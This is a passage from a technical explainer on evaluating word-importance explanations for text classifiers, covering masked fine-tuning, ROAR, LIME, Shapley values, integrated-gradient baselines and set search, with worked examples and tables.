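1. For each text, choose at random whether to keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens.
2. Choose that share of the tokens at random, and take out the others with the replacement function that the explanations will use.
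3. Add the ablated copy to the batch with the original text's label, so that the batch doubles in size.
4. Update the model on the complete and the ablated texts together.

One ablated copy of the film review might consist of *plot thin*, with the label "positive". Hase and colleagues defend keeping this label, although the two words suggest the opposite, because the model can detect that words are missing and has to predict from what is left. If 30% of the training reviews that reduce to such a fragment are positive, the best prediction is a probability of 0.30 for "positive". Training on many fragments with their original labels teaches the model these proportions.

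To test the effect, they trained BERT classifiers on SNLI with ten random seeds for each replacement function except marginalisation, which was too slow. They then repeated the test of accuracy after randomly removing tokens. The new models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than standard models on the ablated inputs, and the differences between replacement functions almost disappeared. The only statistically significant difference left was with 80% of the tokens removed, where blocked attention beat zero embeddings by 2.23 points. Training therefore did far more than the choice of replacement function to make ablated inputs familiar, although this comparison covers only one model and dataset.

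Accuracy on complete texts fell slightly. Hase and colleagues compared the best of ten standard models with the best of ten counterfactually trained models on each dataset:

| Dataset | Standard model, % correct | After counterfactual training, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.84 | 85.08 |
| BoolQ | 74.16 | 73.76 |
| FEVER | 89.66 | 89.72 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.81 | 57.35 |
| SST-2 | 92.89 | 92.43 |
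| MultiRC | 68.96 | 67.76 |

The average drop is 0.7 points. Most of the six differences are smaller than their margins of error, but five go in the same direction, so the drop is probably real. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores often get worse too, but Hase and colleagues do not regard this as a reason to prefer standard models.

The four sparsity levels used in training match those used for sufficiency, but they include only one of the levels used for comprehensiveness, 50%. The model trains on complete texts and half-empty ones, but not on texts with a tenth of their words missing, although it may well cope with them.

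Very short texts are another problem. If developers round the number of kept tokens up, as Hase and colleagues do for explanations, the word in a one-word text is never masked. Counterfactual training would then never include a lone mask token as input to the single-word classifier, so the example that motivated the method would remain unsolved. Adding some fully masked copies to the training data would fix this.

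### What a model learns from incomplete texts

*Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Deng and colleagues, 2021) proposed nearly the same remedy for language models that predict the next word. Hase and colleagues describe this work as concurrent and independent. The method looks for the smallest set of earlier words that leads to the same prediction, so the model must make sensible predictions from incomplete contexts. GPT-2 did not do this. When its only context was the word "the", in any position but the first, its top prediction for the next word was another "the".

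Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on contexts with randomly dropped words, alongside ordinary training. This reduced the repetition without hurting performance on complete texts. A single graphics processor was enough to fine-tune GPT-2 Large this way. The method does not need a trained mask token, since GPT-2 has none. Hase and colleagues consider the method equivalent to counterfactual training with blocked attention.

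Vafa and colleagues tested such training on an artificial language. Each string has 17 random zeros and ones, an equals sign, and a final digit that gives the majority. A model that sees only three of the 17 digits, all of them ones, should give a final one a probability of about 0.79, because ones win if at least six of the 14 hidden digits are ones. The researchers trained one model on complete strings and another with word dropout. When most digits were missing, the model without dropout did not lower its confidence properly. Ordinary test accuracy would not have revealed this difference, because both models predicted equally well from complete strings.

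This training aims for what Vafa and colleagues call *compatibility*. A compatible model's prediction for an incomplete text equals the weighted average of its predictions for the possible completions, which marginalisation computes with a separate language model. Fine-tuning replaces that slow calculation with a single forward pass.

Training the classifier to handle missing words may also give predictable words low scores, which is the main weakness of marginalisation. These scores correctly describe how the new model handles a missing word, but a developer could still miss a shortcut because of them. This effect should get stronger as the training gets closer to its ideal.

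### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar developed a version that covers every level of removal. Their *masked fine-tuning* works as follows:

1. Split each batch in half and leave one half unchanged.
2. For each text in the other half, draw a masking rate at random between 0% and 100%.
3. Replace that share of its tokens, chosen at random, with the mask token, and keep the label.
4. After each pass through the training data, test the model on two copies of the validation set, one complete and one randomly masked. At the end, keep the version of the model that did best on both.

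Drawing the rate first ensures that the model also trains on texts with only a few words left or only a few missing. Such texts would be rare if developers chose uniformly among all possible subsets of a long text's words, because nearly every subset would contain about half the words. Vafa and colleagues noticed the same problem and also sampled subsets of varying lengths.

Masked fine-tuning teaches the single-word classifier what to predict when its only input is the mask token. If 60% of the dictionary's words are positive, its best prediction for a masked word is 0.60, whatever the random seed. The importance of "superb" then measures how far the word moves the model's prediction from that base rate, which is much closer to what people expect from an explanation.

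Madsen and colleagues tested the procedure on 16 classification datasets with two sizes of RoBERTa and five random seeds each. Performance on complete texts did not fall, and on some tasks it improved slightly, perhaps because masking makes the model less likely to memorise its training examples. The unchanged half of the batch is essential, because when they masked every training text, performance fell and training often failed to converge.

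Masked fine-tuning needed about twice as many passes through the data. With the larger RoBERTa, it also failed to converge in up to three of five runs on two artificial question-answering tasks, bAbI-2 and bAbI-3. The results for individual datasets include the failed runs, but the average over all datasets leaves them out. Madsen and colleagues expect better training settings to solve the convergence problem.

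Masked fine-tuning caused no measured loss in performance and counterfactual training caused a loss of 0.7 points, but the studies used different models, training settings and mostly different datasets, so they don't establish that masked fine-tuning preserves performance better. Its clear advantage is a wider range of masking rates, which covers comprehensiveness as well as sufficiency.

### Checking that masked texts are familiar

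Nobody knows how accurate a classifier should be on a text with 40% of its words masked. But when every word is masked, only the text's length remains, and a classifier should do at least as well as one that always chooses the most common label. In BoolQ that label is correct 62% of the time, so a model that always gives the other answer to fully masked texts would score only 38%.

Standard models fell below this majority-class baseline, clear evidence that they handle fully masked texts badly. Models with masked fine-tuning reached it. The check is easy to run and interpret, but it tests only fully masked texts. A model could learn the right response to those and still behave strangely when only a few words are masked.

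For the range in between, Madsen and colleagues used a statistical test called MaSF, which Matan and colleagues had designed for images. It compares the network's internal activity on a masked text with its activity on validation texts randomly masked as in training. For each number in a layer's output, the test takes the largest value across the text's tokens and calculates how extreme it is among those from the validation texts.

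This produces a great many p-values, and some will be small by chance. The test therefore combines them into one p-value per text, using Simes's method within each layer and Fisher's method across layers. (The name comes from the sequence of maximum, Simes and Fisher.) It then applies Simes's method again to get one p-value for the whole test set. If this is below 0.05, the set probably contains texts unlike those the network was trained on.

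Madsen and colleagues applied the test to texts in which they had masked the words that various importance measures ranked highest. Only masked fine-tuning consistently kept the results above the threshold. This is stronger evidence than good accuracy after random removal, because the test used the kind of removal that explanations involve.

MaSF can find evidence that inputs are unfamiliar, but a p-value above 0.05 means only that the test detected no difference, not that the inputs are familiar. The test ignores the model's predictions, so its results have to be read together with the model's accuracy. It can also raise false alarms. It flagged fully masked texts in a few datasets, including bAbI-2, where the model's accuracy showed no problem. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the small number of almost completely masked texts in the validation data.

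### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues had instead concluded from their experiment with missing pixels that they should leave the original model unchanged and train new ones to judge its explanations. Their method, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), uses an importance method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and trains a new network from scratch on the result. A good ranking should make the new network's accuracy fall faster than a random ranking does.

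Retraining makes the test computationally intensive. Hooker and colleagues evaluated 18 importance methods at five levels of removal and trained five networks in each case, for a total of 450 training runs on each of three image collections. ROAR also evaluates explanations only in sets, so it cannot be used to check the explanation of a particular decision.

A more basic objection is that the explanations describe the predictions of the original network, not the retrained one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that if accuracy still falls after retraining, the missing inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. One of their own experiments shows why the difference between the models matters.

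Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, four of which weakly reflected the quantity that determines the label. All 16 also contained much larger shared noise. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, but with retraining it stayed level until they began removing the informative features. They conclude that the test correctly identifies the bad ranking only when the model is retrained.

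But the 12 features were useful to the original model. They reveal the size of the disturbance, which a linear model can subtract from the other four features to recover the weak trace. Replacing the 12 with a constant spoils this subtraction, but a newly trained model can learn to cancel the disturbance using the four informative features alone. ROAR therefore correctly shows that the task doesn't require the 12 features, but wrongly suggests that the original model didn't depend on them. It probably did, and an explanation of that model should report this.

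Redundant words cause a similar difficulty in text. If a review ends "truly superb and moving", a retrained classifier can learn to rely on "moving" after "superb" is masked, and its accuracy may not fall. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) addressed this with Recursive ROAR, which masks a portion of the tokens ranked as important, retrains the classifier, recalculates the importance scores with the new model, and masks more. Once "superb" is masked, "moving" can rise to the top of the ranking and be masked in the next round.

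The study applied Recursive ROAR to four importance measures on eight datasets, with RoBERTa and an older type of network. Each measure's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task, contrary to earlier evaluations in computer vision. This is a reason to test explanations on the classifier in use, which a method based on retraining cannot do.

Retraining can also leak the correct label, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar point out in their criticism of both methods. Suppose the explanations cause praise to be removed from positive reviews and complaints from negative ones. The word "dull" would then survive mainly in positive reviews, and a new classifier could learn to treat it as a sign of a positive review. Its accuracy would stay high because the pattern of missing words reveals the label. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in ROAR scores related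 to how blurry an importance map is.

Masked fine-tuning keeps Recursive ROAR's cycle of masking words and recalculating their importance, but without the retraining. The developer trains one classifier, deploys it, and can test any explanation of its decisions with ordinary forward passes. Random masking also leaks nothing about the label, because the words are chosen without regard to it.

### Random gaps and existing classifiers

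Removing words at random during training still doesn't match how people create explanations. A random procedure that keeps two of the film review's ten words will select "truly" and "superb" only about once in 45 attempts, whereas a search method looks specifically for the pairs with the most extreme effects. A classifier trained on typical gaps may still not behave sensibly on those pairs, although Madsen and colleagues' MaSF results are reassuring for the importance measures they tested.

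Training on real explanations would make the training inputs more like those used to test explanations, but Hase and colleagues estimate that it could require up to 1,000 times as many forward passes. They tried it on a small scale, for example by using real explanations only in the last pass through the training data. This still took a lot of computation, and the training data kept shifting because the explanations could change whenever the model did. Some of the resulting models scored much like standard ones on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which Hase and colleagues took as a sign that they handled ablated inputs less well than models trained on random gaps.

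The greater practical limit is that all these procedures must be done before deployment. Madsen and colleagues call this a significant limitation of their method. If a bank has already rejected an applicant with a standard classifier, fine-tuning a new version cannot explain the rejection, because the new classifier may give the same answer for other reasons. Counterfactual training and masked fine-tuning would then share ROAR's weakness of explaining a model that did not make the decision.

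For an existing classifier, the majority-class check is a partial substitute for this training. A developer can mask or delete every word in a text and compare the classifier's output with the share of each label in the training data. A confident prediction far from those shares suggests that importance scores from texts missing many words partly reflect an arbitrary response to the missing words. An output close to those shares is weaker evidence, because the classifier may still mishandle texts missing only some words.

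## Estimating a score for each word, and choosing the baseline

An estimation method takes a classifier and a text and returns a score for each token. Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values run the classifier on ablated inputs, so their scores depend on the replacement function. Plain gradients measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the embeddings, without removing any tokens. Integrated gradients add up these gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real text, so the developer also has to choose a baseline.

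### Leaving out one word at a time

A word's leave-one-out score is the classifier's confidence on the complete text minus its confidence with only that word removed. The 0.52 for "superb" under deletion is a leave-one-out score. Scoring all ten words of the film review takes eleven forward passes, one for the complete text and one with each word removed.

A negative score means that the word counted against the label. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), an early study of word scores, used negative scores to find words that misled sentiment classifiers. One was "happy" in "happy ending", which describes a plot without praising the film. Another case was "the smartest bonehead", where a word of praise is part of an insult.

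Leave-one-out fails when words are redundant. Zhou and Shah give the example *This movie is great, superb and beautiful*. Suppose the classifier's confidence is 0.96 as long as at least one of the three adjectives remains, and 0.51 when all three are missing. (These figures are fictitious, like those in the other examples below.) Removing any one adjective changes nothing, so each scores zero, although together they account for 0.45 of the confidence. If removing "movie" lowers the confidence by 0.01, "movie" ranks as the most important word in the sentence. A different replacement function would not help, because leave-one-out never removes all three adjectives at once.

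Words that work only in combination cause the opposite error. If a positive prediction depends on the phrase "not bad", removing either word may reverse it, and each word then gets credit for the whole effect.

Zhou and Shah prove that no explanation can beat leave-one-out on two tests that also remove words one at a time. One test checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the label, and the other compares the ranking with the size of the effect of removing each word.

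### LIME and Shapley values

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, removes several words at once. Hase and colleagues ran it as follows:

1. Draw a random number of tokens to remove, and choose at random which ones.
2. Remove them with the replacement function (here blocked attention) and record the classifier's confidence in the original label.
3. Repeat this many times, giving more weight to ablated inputs that are more similar to the complete text.
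4. Fit a linear model that predicts the confidence from which tokens are present.
5. Use each token's coefficient in the linear model as its score.

Let *zᵢ* be 1 if token *i* is present and 0 if it is missing. The linear model is *m(z) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …*, and LIME chooses the coefficients that minimise

*Σ π(x, x̃) · [m(z) − p(x̃)]² + Ω(m)*

where the sum runs over the ablated inputs *x̃*, *π* is the similarity weight, *p* is the classifier's confidence, and *Ω* is a penalty for complicated models. Hase and colleagues used 996 forward passes for each explanation.

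With the three adjectives, LIME does better than leave-one-out because some of its samples lack all three. There are eight ways to keep or remove three words. If all eight have equal weight and there is no penalty, each adjective gets a score of about 0.11. The fit is still poor, because adding up separate contributions cannot express the rule that one adjective is enough. For the complete sentence, the linear model predicts a confidence of 1.07, which is impossible for a probability. The scores also depend on the similarity weights. The more weight they give to nearly complete texts, the closer the three scores get to zero, which is the score leave-one-out gives each adjective.

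Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For text, the calculation starts from an input with every word removed and restores the words one at a time in a random order. Each word gets credit for the change in confidence when it returns, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In the example, the first adjective to return raises the confidence by 0.45 and the other two add nothing. Each adjective is the first of the three to return in a third of the orders, so each gets 0.15. The scores for all words add up to the difference between the confidence on the complete text and on the empty one.

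Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, give the formula in a form equivalent to this:

*φᵢ = (1/N) · Σₖ average of [v(S with i) − v(S)]*

Here *N* is the number of tokens, *k* runs from 0 to *N* − 1, the average covers every set *S* of *k* tokens that excludes *i*, and *v(S)* is the confidence when only the tokens in *S* remain. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of tokens. The ten-word review has 1,024 possible sets, but a text of 25 words has more than 33 million, so in practice developers have to approximate. One approximation, KernelSHAP, is closely related to LIME. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that a linear regression on ablated inputs yields Shapley values when the weights are chosen suitably.

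Sarpong and Commey consider the definition of *v(S)* often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation. The missing positions can receive reference values regardless of the remaining words, or values that are likely given those words, as in marginalisation. The two approaches generally produce different Shapley values when features depend on one another, as the words of a sentence do.

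Every Shapley ordering also starts with an empty text, then a single word. Standard models are least suited to these inputs, so any arbitrary output directly affects the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this concern as speculation when they proposed integrated gradients as an alternative.

### Plain gradients

The gradient measures how fast the classifier's output would change if any one number in the input embeddings increased slightly. One forward pass and one backward pass, as in training, produce the gradients for every token, so this method takes the least computation of the five. It needs neither a replacement function nor a baseline.

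Each token has hundreds of slopes, which have to be combined into one score. Hase and colleagues add them up, while Zhou and Shah take the square root of the sum of their squares, which is the length of the gradient. If a token's slopes were 0.4, −0.5 and 0.1, its score would be 0 by the sum and about 0.65 by the length. Hase and colleagues also start from the predicted probability, while Zhou and Shah start from the logit, the model's raw score before it becomes a probability. Both studies call their method the "vanilla gradient".

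Saturation is a more serious problem. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with the function *f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)*, which rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns no importance to *x*, although setting *x* to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Similarly, when a classifier already has high confidence in its label for a review, small changes in "superb" may barely affect its output, even if the word is the reason for that confidence.

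A variant called input × gradient multiplies each slope by the corresponding number in the embedding. The sum of these products for a token estimates how much the output would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, so the method implicitly uses a zero baseline. The estimate still relies on the slope at a single point, so saturation remains a problem.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients measure the slope at many points between the baseline and the input. Let *x′* be the baseline, *x* the input, and *F* the output being explained. The score of the *i*th number in the input is

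*IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα*

As *α* goes from 0 to 1, all the numbers change together in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope along this line, and the factor in front is the change in number *i* from baseline to input. For text, a token's score is the sum of the scores of all the numbers in its embedding.

In the saturation example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The slope is 1 on the first half of the line between them and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in output.

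This is a case of a general property called *completeness*:

*Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)*

If the classifier's confidence is 0.92 for the film review and 0.50 for the baseline, the word scores add up to the difference, 0.42. A different baseline can change both this total and how it is divided among the words.

A computer approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at evenly spaced steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the result within 5% of the exact value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model whose output was more strongly curved. Because of completeness, the scores should approximately add up to the difference in output. If they do not, the calculation needs more steps.

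### Three baselines with the same output

A small example shows how much depends on the baseline. Let *f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂*, and let the input be (2, 1), where the output is 2. The slope with respect to *x₁* is *x₂*, and the slope with respect to *x₂* is *x₁*. Starting from the baseline (1, 0), *x₂* goes from 0 to 1, so the average slope for *x₁* is 0.5. Meanwhile *x₁* goes from 1 to 2, so the average slope for *x₂* is 1.5. Both variables travel a distance of 1, and their scores are 0.5 and 1.5. The same calculation for two other baselines gives:

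| Baseline | Average slope × distance for *x₁* | Average slope × distance for *x₂* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 2 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 2 |

The output is 0 at all three baselines, and each set of scores adds up to 2. But the two variables have equal scores in the first row, *x₂* scores three times as high as *x₁* in the second, and *x₁* scores higher in the third. A variable's score is lower when the baseline already contains part of its value.

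Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to choose a baseline where the output is near zero, so that the scores can be read as dividing up the output itself. All three baselines pass both this test and the completeness check, so neither is a reason to prefer one baseline over another. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that a near-zero output is not enough. Someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, and an explanation that used this picture as the baseline would contain traces of the microscope. They therefore also want the baseline to convey a complete absence of signal, but whether it does depends on what the numbers mean, which can't be determined from the formula for *f*.

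Shapley values that use the same three points as reference values produce the same scores here, so this is not limited to integrated gradients. Leave-one-out with zeros gives each variable 2, which counts the interaction twice. The plain gradient at (2, 1) is 1 for *x₁* and 2 for *x₂*, a ranking that does not depend on any baseline.

Two methods can also disagree when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with (1, 3) as the input and (0, 0) as the baseline. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one along the path from the baseline to the input, while Shapley values give each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

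### What image researchers learned about baselines

For images, the usual baseline is a black picture. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, showed that this choice hides black objects in the explanation. The formula multiplies each slope by the distance from the baseline, so a black pixel gets a score of zero, however much the network relied on it. Any other single-colour baseline hides objects of its own colour in the same way.

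They give a medical example of the same problem. Suppose a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's level is recorded as 0. An all-zero baseline treats this extreme value as if it were missing, so blood sugar gets no importance, although a level of 0 would be fatal.

Sturmfels and colleagues considered several alternatives. The picture furthest from the input avoids the blind spot but carries a lot of information about the input. A blurred copy leads to higher scores for fine detail, because blurring hardly changes pixels that resemble their neighbours. Random noise can match the input by chance at some pixels. Averaging the scores over many baselines reduces this last problem, and *expected gradients* does so efficiently by drawing a new baseline and a new point on the path for each gradient. But the developer still has to choose the distribution from which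 the baselines come, and Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether this only postpones the problem.

### Zeros, padding, masks and averages

Text has no obvious equivalent of a black picture. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a zero embedding, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so a vector of length zero should represent a completely unimportant word. This argument works best when training on the task itself shaped the embeddings. BERT's embeddings come mainly from pre-training, and a word that helps predict its neighbours can be irrelevant to the sentiment of a review, so a short embedding is weaker evidence that a word is unimportant to the classification task. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports that integrated gradients showed no discernible pattern on a question-answering model. It speculates that the zero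 baseline was the cause and describes the choice of a better one as an open issue.

Another option is to replace the text with padding tokens. *Token Prediction as Implicit Classification to Identify LLM-Generated Text* (2023) used this baseline, with 100 steps, to check whether a classifier that detects machine-written text relied too heavily on punctuation, and found substantial scores on other tokens as well. Padding is easy to implement and keeps the text the same length, but a model normally ignores padding tokens, so there is little reason to expect their embedding to represent missing information.

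*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues for the mask token instead. An untrained padding embedding could by chance lie close to some words and far from others, and the close words would get misleadingly low scores. The mask token replaced randomly chosen words during pre-training, so ideally it is equally close to every word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also prefers the mask token, but suggests that padding is a poor baseline because pre-training or fine-tuning may have changed its embedding, which partly contradicts the first argument. Both arguments could be true of different models, so a developer would have to check which applies.

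*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* supports its preference with measurements of a model's output on texts made entirely of one token:

| Maximum length in tokens | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Output for padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

The mask token gives an output close to zero for texts of 25 tokens or more, but has almost no advantage for texts of one token. So whether a baseline is neutral can depend on the text's length. The three-baseline example is also a reason not to treat these outputs as proof of a good explanation.

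The near-zero rule needs adjusting when the output is a probability and there are only two labels, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and no baseline can bring both near zero. For a balanced set of film reviews, the neutral output is 0.50, the share of each label, as in the majority-class check.

The *mean embedding* is a single baseline, the average of the embeddings of the whole vocabulary. Like the zero embedding, it does not correspond to any word. Another option is to use many real texts as baselines and average the resulting explanations. For the film review, these texts could be ten-word passages from other reviews. If the classifier's average confidence in "positive" for these passages is 0.50, the scores still add up to 0.42, but they now explain how this review differs from typical ones. Every baseline is a text that the classifier can handle, though the points between each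 baseline and the review are still mixtures of unrelated words. The explanation also depends on the sample, so a developer who uses only positive reviews as baselines will get a different one.

### When a mask means that information is missing

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that the mask token is a meaningful baseline only for a model trained to treat it as one. Ordinary decoder-only models have no such training, and zero embeddings and padding are out-of-distribution for them. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to reconstruct texts in which a random share of the tokens, from none to all, is replaced with mask tokens. It therefore has a trained representation of "no information at this position".

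The argument agrees with the case for masked fine-tuning, though the two are not entirely independent because Andreas Madsen worked on both. It also counts against using an all-mask baseline for a standard BERT classifier, because pre-training masked only a small share of each text.

Masked fine-tuning, however, covers only the two ends of the path, because it uses whole tokens. Halfway between the baseline and the film review, the classifier receives ten embeddings that are each half mask and half word, and no such mixtures occur in its training. Leave-one-out and Shapley values never use these mixtures, so they better suit a classifier that has learned to handle missing words.

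### Measured effects on text

The most direct comparison comes from Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. They explained the scores of BERTAgent, a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the capacity to set and pursue goals. Scores can be positive or negative, so zero is a natural neutral point. They used 4,735 tweets and sentences from four sources, including film reviews and accounts of verbal aggression. For each text, they computed integrated gradients with 300 steps from each of four baselines, leaving the special tokens at the ends unchanged.

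The choice of baseline had only a weak effect on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The zero, padding and mean-embedding baselines performed about equally well. The mask token was consistently the worst on both measures, except on sufficiency for the larger explanations, and the difference was statistically significant. Zeros also gave the output closest to neutral at almost every text length, so Aghababaei and colleagues chose them.

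Using mask tokens as the baseline produced the worst ranking, but the scores came closest to adding up to the difference in output. Padding and the mean embedding had the largest errors in this sum. Increasing the number of steps from 50 to 1,000 left sufficiency and comprehensiveness almost unchanged, although the approximation error kept falling until about 300 steps. A developer who needs only a ranking can probably use fewer steps than one who needs the exact scores.

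These results are evidence against recommending the mask token for every BERT-style classifier. They are also what we would expect if a mask baseline needs specific training, assuming that BERTAgent was fine-tuned on complete texts in the usual way. They do not show that the choice of baseline is harmless, because curves averaged over many texts hide how often the top-ranked word changed in individual texts, which matters to someone contesting a decision about one text. The test also has to replace the removed words with a filler, which could favour a baseline it resembles.

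### Different paths through the embeddings

A straight line from zero to "superb" passes through points that are not the embedding of any word. Sanyal and Ren's *discretized integrated gradients* bends the path so that its intermediate points lie near real words. The scores still satisfy completeness, but the method has to search the vocabulary for suitable neighbours. Aghababaei and colleagues left it out of their comparison because of this extra work and because it had not consistently improved on the original method with RoBERTa.

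Sequential integrated gradients keep the straight line but move one word at a time. To score "superb", the method starts from the complete review with a mask token in that slot and gradually turns the mask into "superb". The other nine words stay in place, so the baseline is much closer to a normal sentence. However, the procedure has to be repeated for every word, and the scores as a set no longer satisfy completeness. The method also has the same weakness as leave-one-out. In the sentence with three adjectives, "superb" and "beautiful" are present along the whole path for "great". Completeness still holds along each separate path, so "great" again scores zero.

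Aghababaei and colleagues found that the sequential version took ten times as long and improved only comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about ten tokens. They ran it with zeros instead of the mask token the method was designed for, so the test does not rule out a benefit from the original version.

### Reporting the choices

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested eight versions of integrated gradients in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, combining two kinds of output (probability or logit), two baselines (zeros or a special token) and two numbers of steps (100 or 1,000). Readers cannot reproduce a paper's explanations if it names only the method and omits these choices.

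Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist to make such choices visible. It builds on five questions that separate one method from another:

| Choice | Question it answers | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a word to be absent? | Shapley values |
| Reference | What is the input compared with? | Integrated gradients |
| Path | Which points lie between the two? | Integrated gradients |
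| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME, leave-one-out |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the network? | Methods that trace credit layer by layer |

Their central claim is that every feature-attribution method makes assumptions, so researchers should report those assumptions with any ranking. The checklist makes explanations easier to reproduce and compare, but it does not identify the right baseline. A study could fully report an all-padding baseline that was a poor choice.

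### From scores to a set of words

The developer must rank the tokens before keeping the top *k*, where the sparsity level sets *k*. If a word consists of several tokens, their scores can be added up first, as Aghababaei and colleagues do. The developer must also decide how to treat negative scores. A *signed* ranking puts the words that most favour the predicted label first and those that oppose it last. An *absolute* ranking ignores the sign, so strong evidence against the label also ranks high.

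Suppose "superb" scores 0.52, "truly" 0.03 and "thin" −0.06, with every other word closer to zero. The signed ranking puts "superb" and "truly" first, the two words that best explain why the classifier chose "positive". The absolute ranking puts "superb" and "thin" first, the two words that influenced the classifier most, in either direction. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure support for the predicted label, so they favour the signed ranking.

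Madsen, Reddy and Chandar compared signed and unsigned scores by masking words in order of importance and comparing the loss of performance with that from a random order. On SST-2, integrated gradients scored 31.8 with signs and 13.7 without, and leave-one-out scored 51.6 and 16.6, where higher is better. Signs did not always help; signed input × gradient did worse than random order on the same dataset. Madsen and colleagues also warn that the comparison may be unfair, because masking by signed score can remove all the support for a label while leaving the opposing words in place, which pushes the model towards the opposite answer. They note that papers often don't report which version they used, so readers may have to check the code.

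Aghababaei and colleagues set a word's score to zero in their visualisations when its sign opposes the overall prediction, to avoid confusing readers. This makes the display easier to read but hides the evidence against the prediction, which someone contesting a decision may want most.

Choosing the top *k* words also assumes that the best individual words make the best set. With *k* = 2, ranking by Shapley values selects two of the three adjectives in the redundant example, although the second adds nothing to the first. Pairing one adjective with a lower-ranked word might preserve more of the confidence, but separate scores can't show this because they don't record how words combine.

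### Explainers trained to output masks

Another approach trains a second neural network, an explainer, to decide which tokens to keep. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, built one that multiplies each token's embedding by a value between 0 and 1. Low values shrink the embedding towards zero, so this method also uses a zero baseline. The classifier stays fixed while the explainer learns to keep tokens that preserve the right answer, discard tokens that are uninformative, and select a limited number of continuous passages. Most of the computation happens in training, after which each explanation takes a single run of the explainer.

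Although the method is meant for text, Berman and colleagues tested it only on DNA sequences, with a classifier that identifies the organism's biological group. At the broadest level, the classifier's accuracy was 99.05% on complete sequences and 98.39% with the learned masks, but it fell to 76.42% when they rounded the mask values to 0 or 1. At the most detailed level, rounding reduced accuracy from 69.88% to 40.86%. A token with a mask value of 0.3 looks unimportant in the explanation, but the classifier can still use it because its embedding points in the same direction as before. The high accuracy with unrounded masks therefore does not show that the highlighted passages are sufficient for classification.

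An explainer of this kind also has to learn a general rule that works on new texts. In early experiments, Hase and colleagues found that a trained explainer performed far worse than optimising a separate mask for each text, so they left such models out of their main comparison. They suggest that a general mapping from texts to good explanations may be hard to learn.

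## Searching for the best set of words

Search methods test whole sets of words, so they can find combinations that scoring each word separately misses. Hase and colleagues compared seven such methods, four of them new, and usually allowed each one a total of 1,000 forward and backward passes through the network per explanation.

### The number of possible sets

Suppose a text has *n* tokens and the sparsity level allows *k* of them to stay. For sufficiency, the task is to choose the *k* tokens that keep the classifier's confidence highest. (The confidence on the complete text is fixed, so the same choice gives the lowest sufficiency.) For comprehensiveness, the task is to choose the tokens whose removal lowers the confidence most. The number of ways to keep *k* of *n* tokens is

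*n! / (k! · (n − k)!)*

which grows very quickly with the length of the text:

| Text | Tokens | Sets at the 5% level | Sets at the 20% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten-word film review | 10 | 10 | 45 |
| An average SNLI input | 25 | 300 | 53,130 |
| An average BoolQ passage | 122 | 67 billion | about 7 × 10²⁵ |

The four-word review *not bad at all* is short enough to list every pair. Suppose a classifier labels it positive with a confidence of 0.90, and the explanation may contain two words. (All figures for this review are fictitious.)

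| Pair | *p* with only the pair kept | Sufficiency | *p* with the pair removed | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| at, all | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| not, all | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
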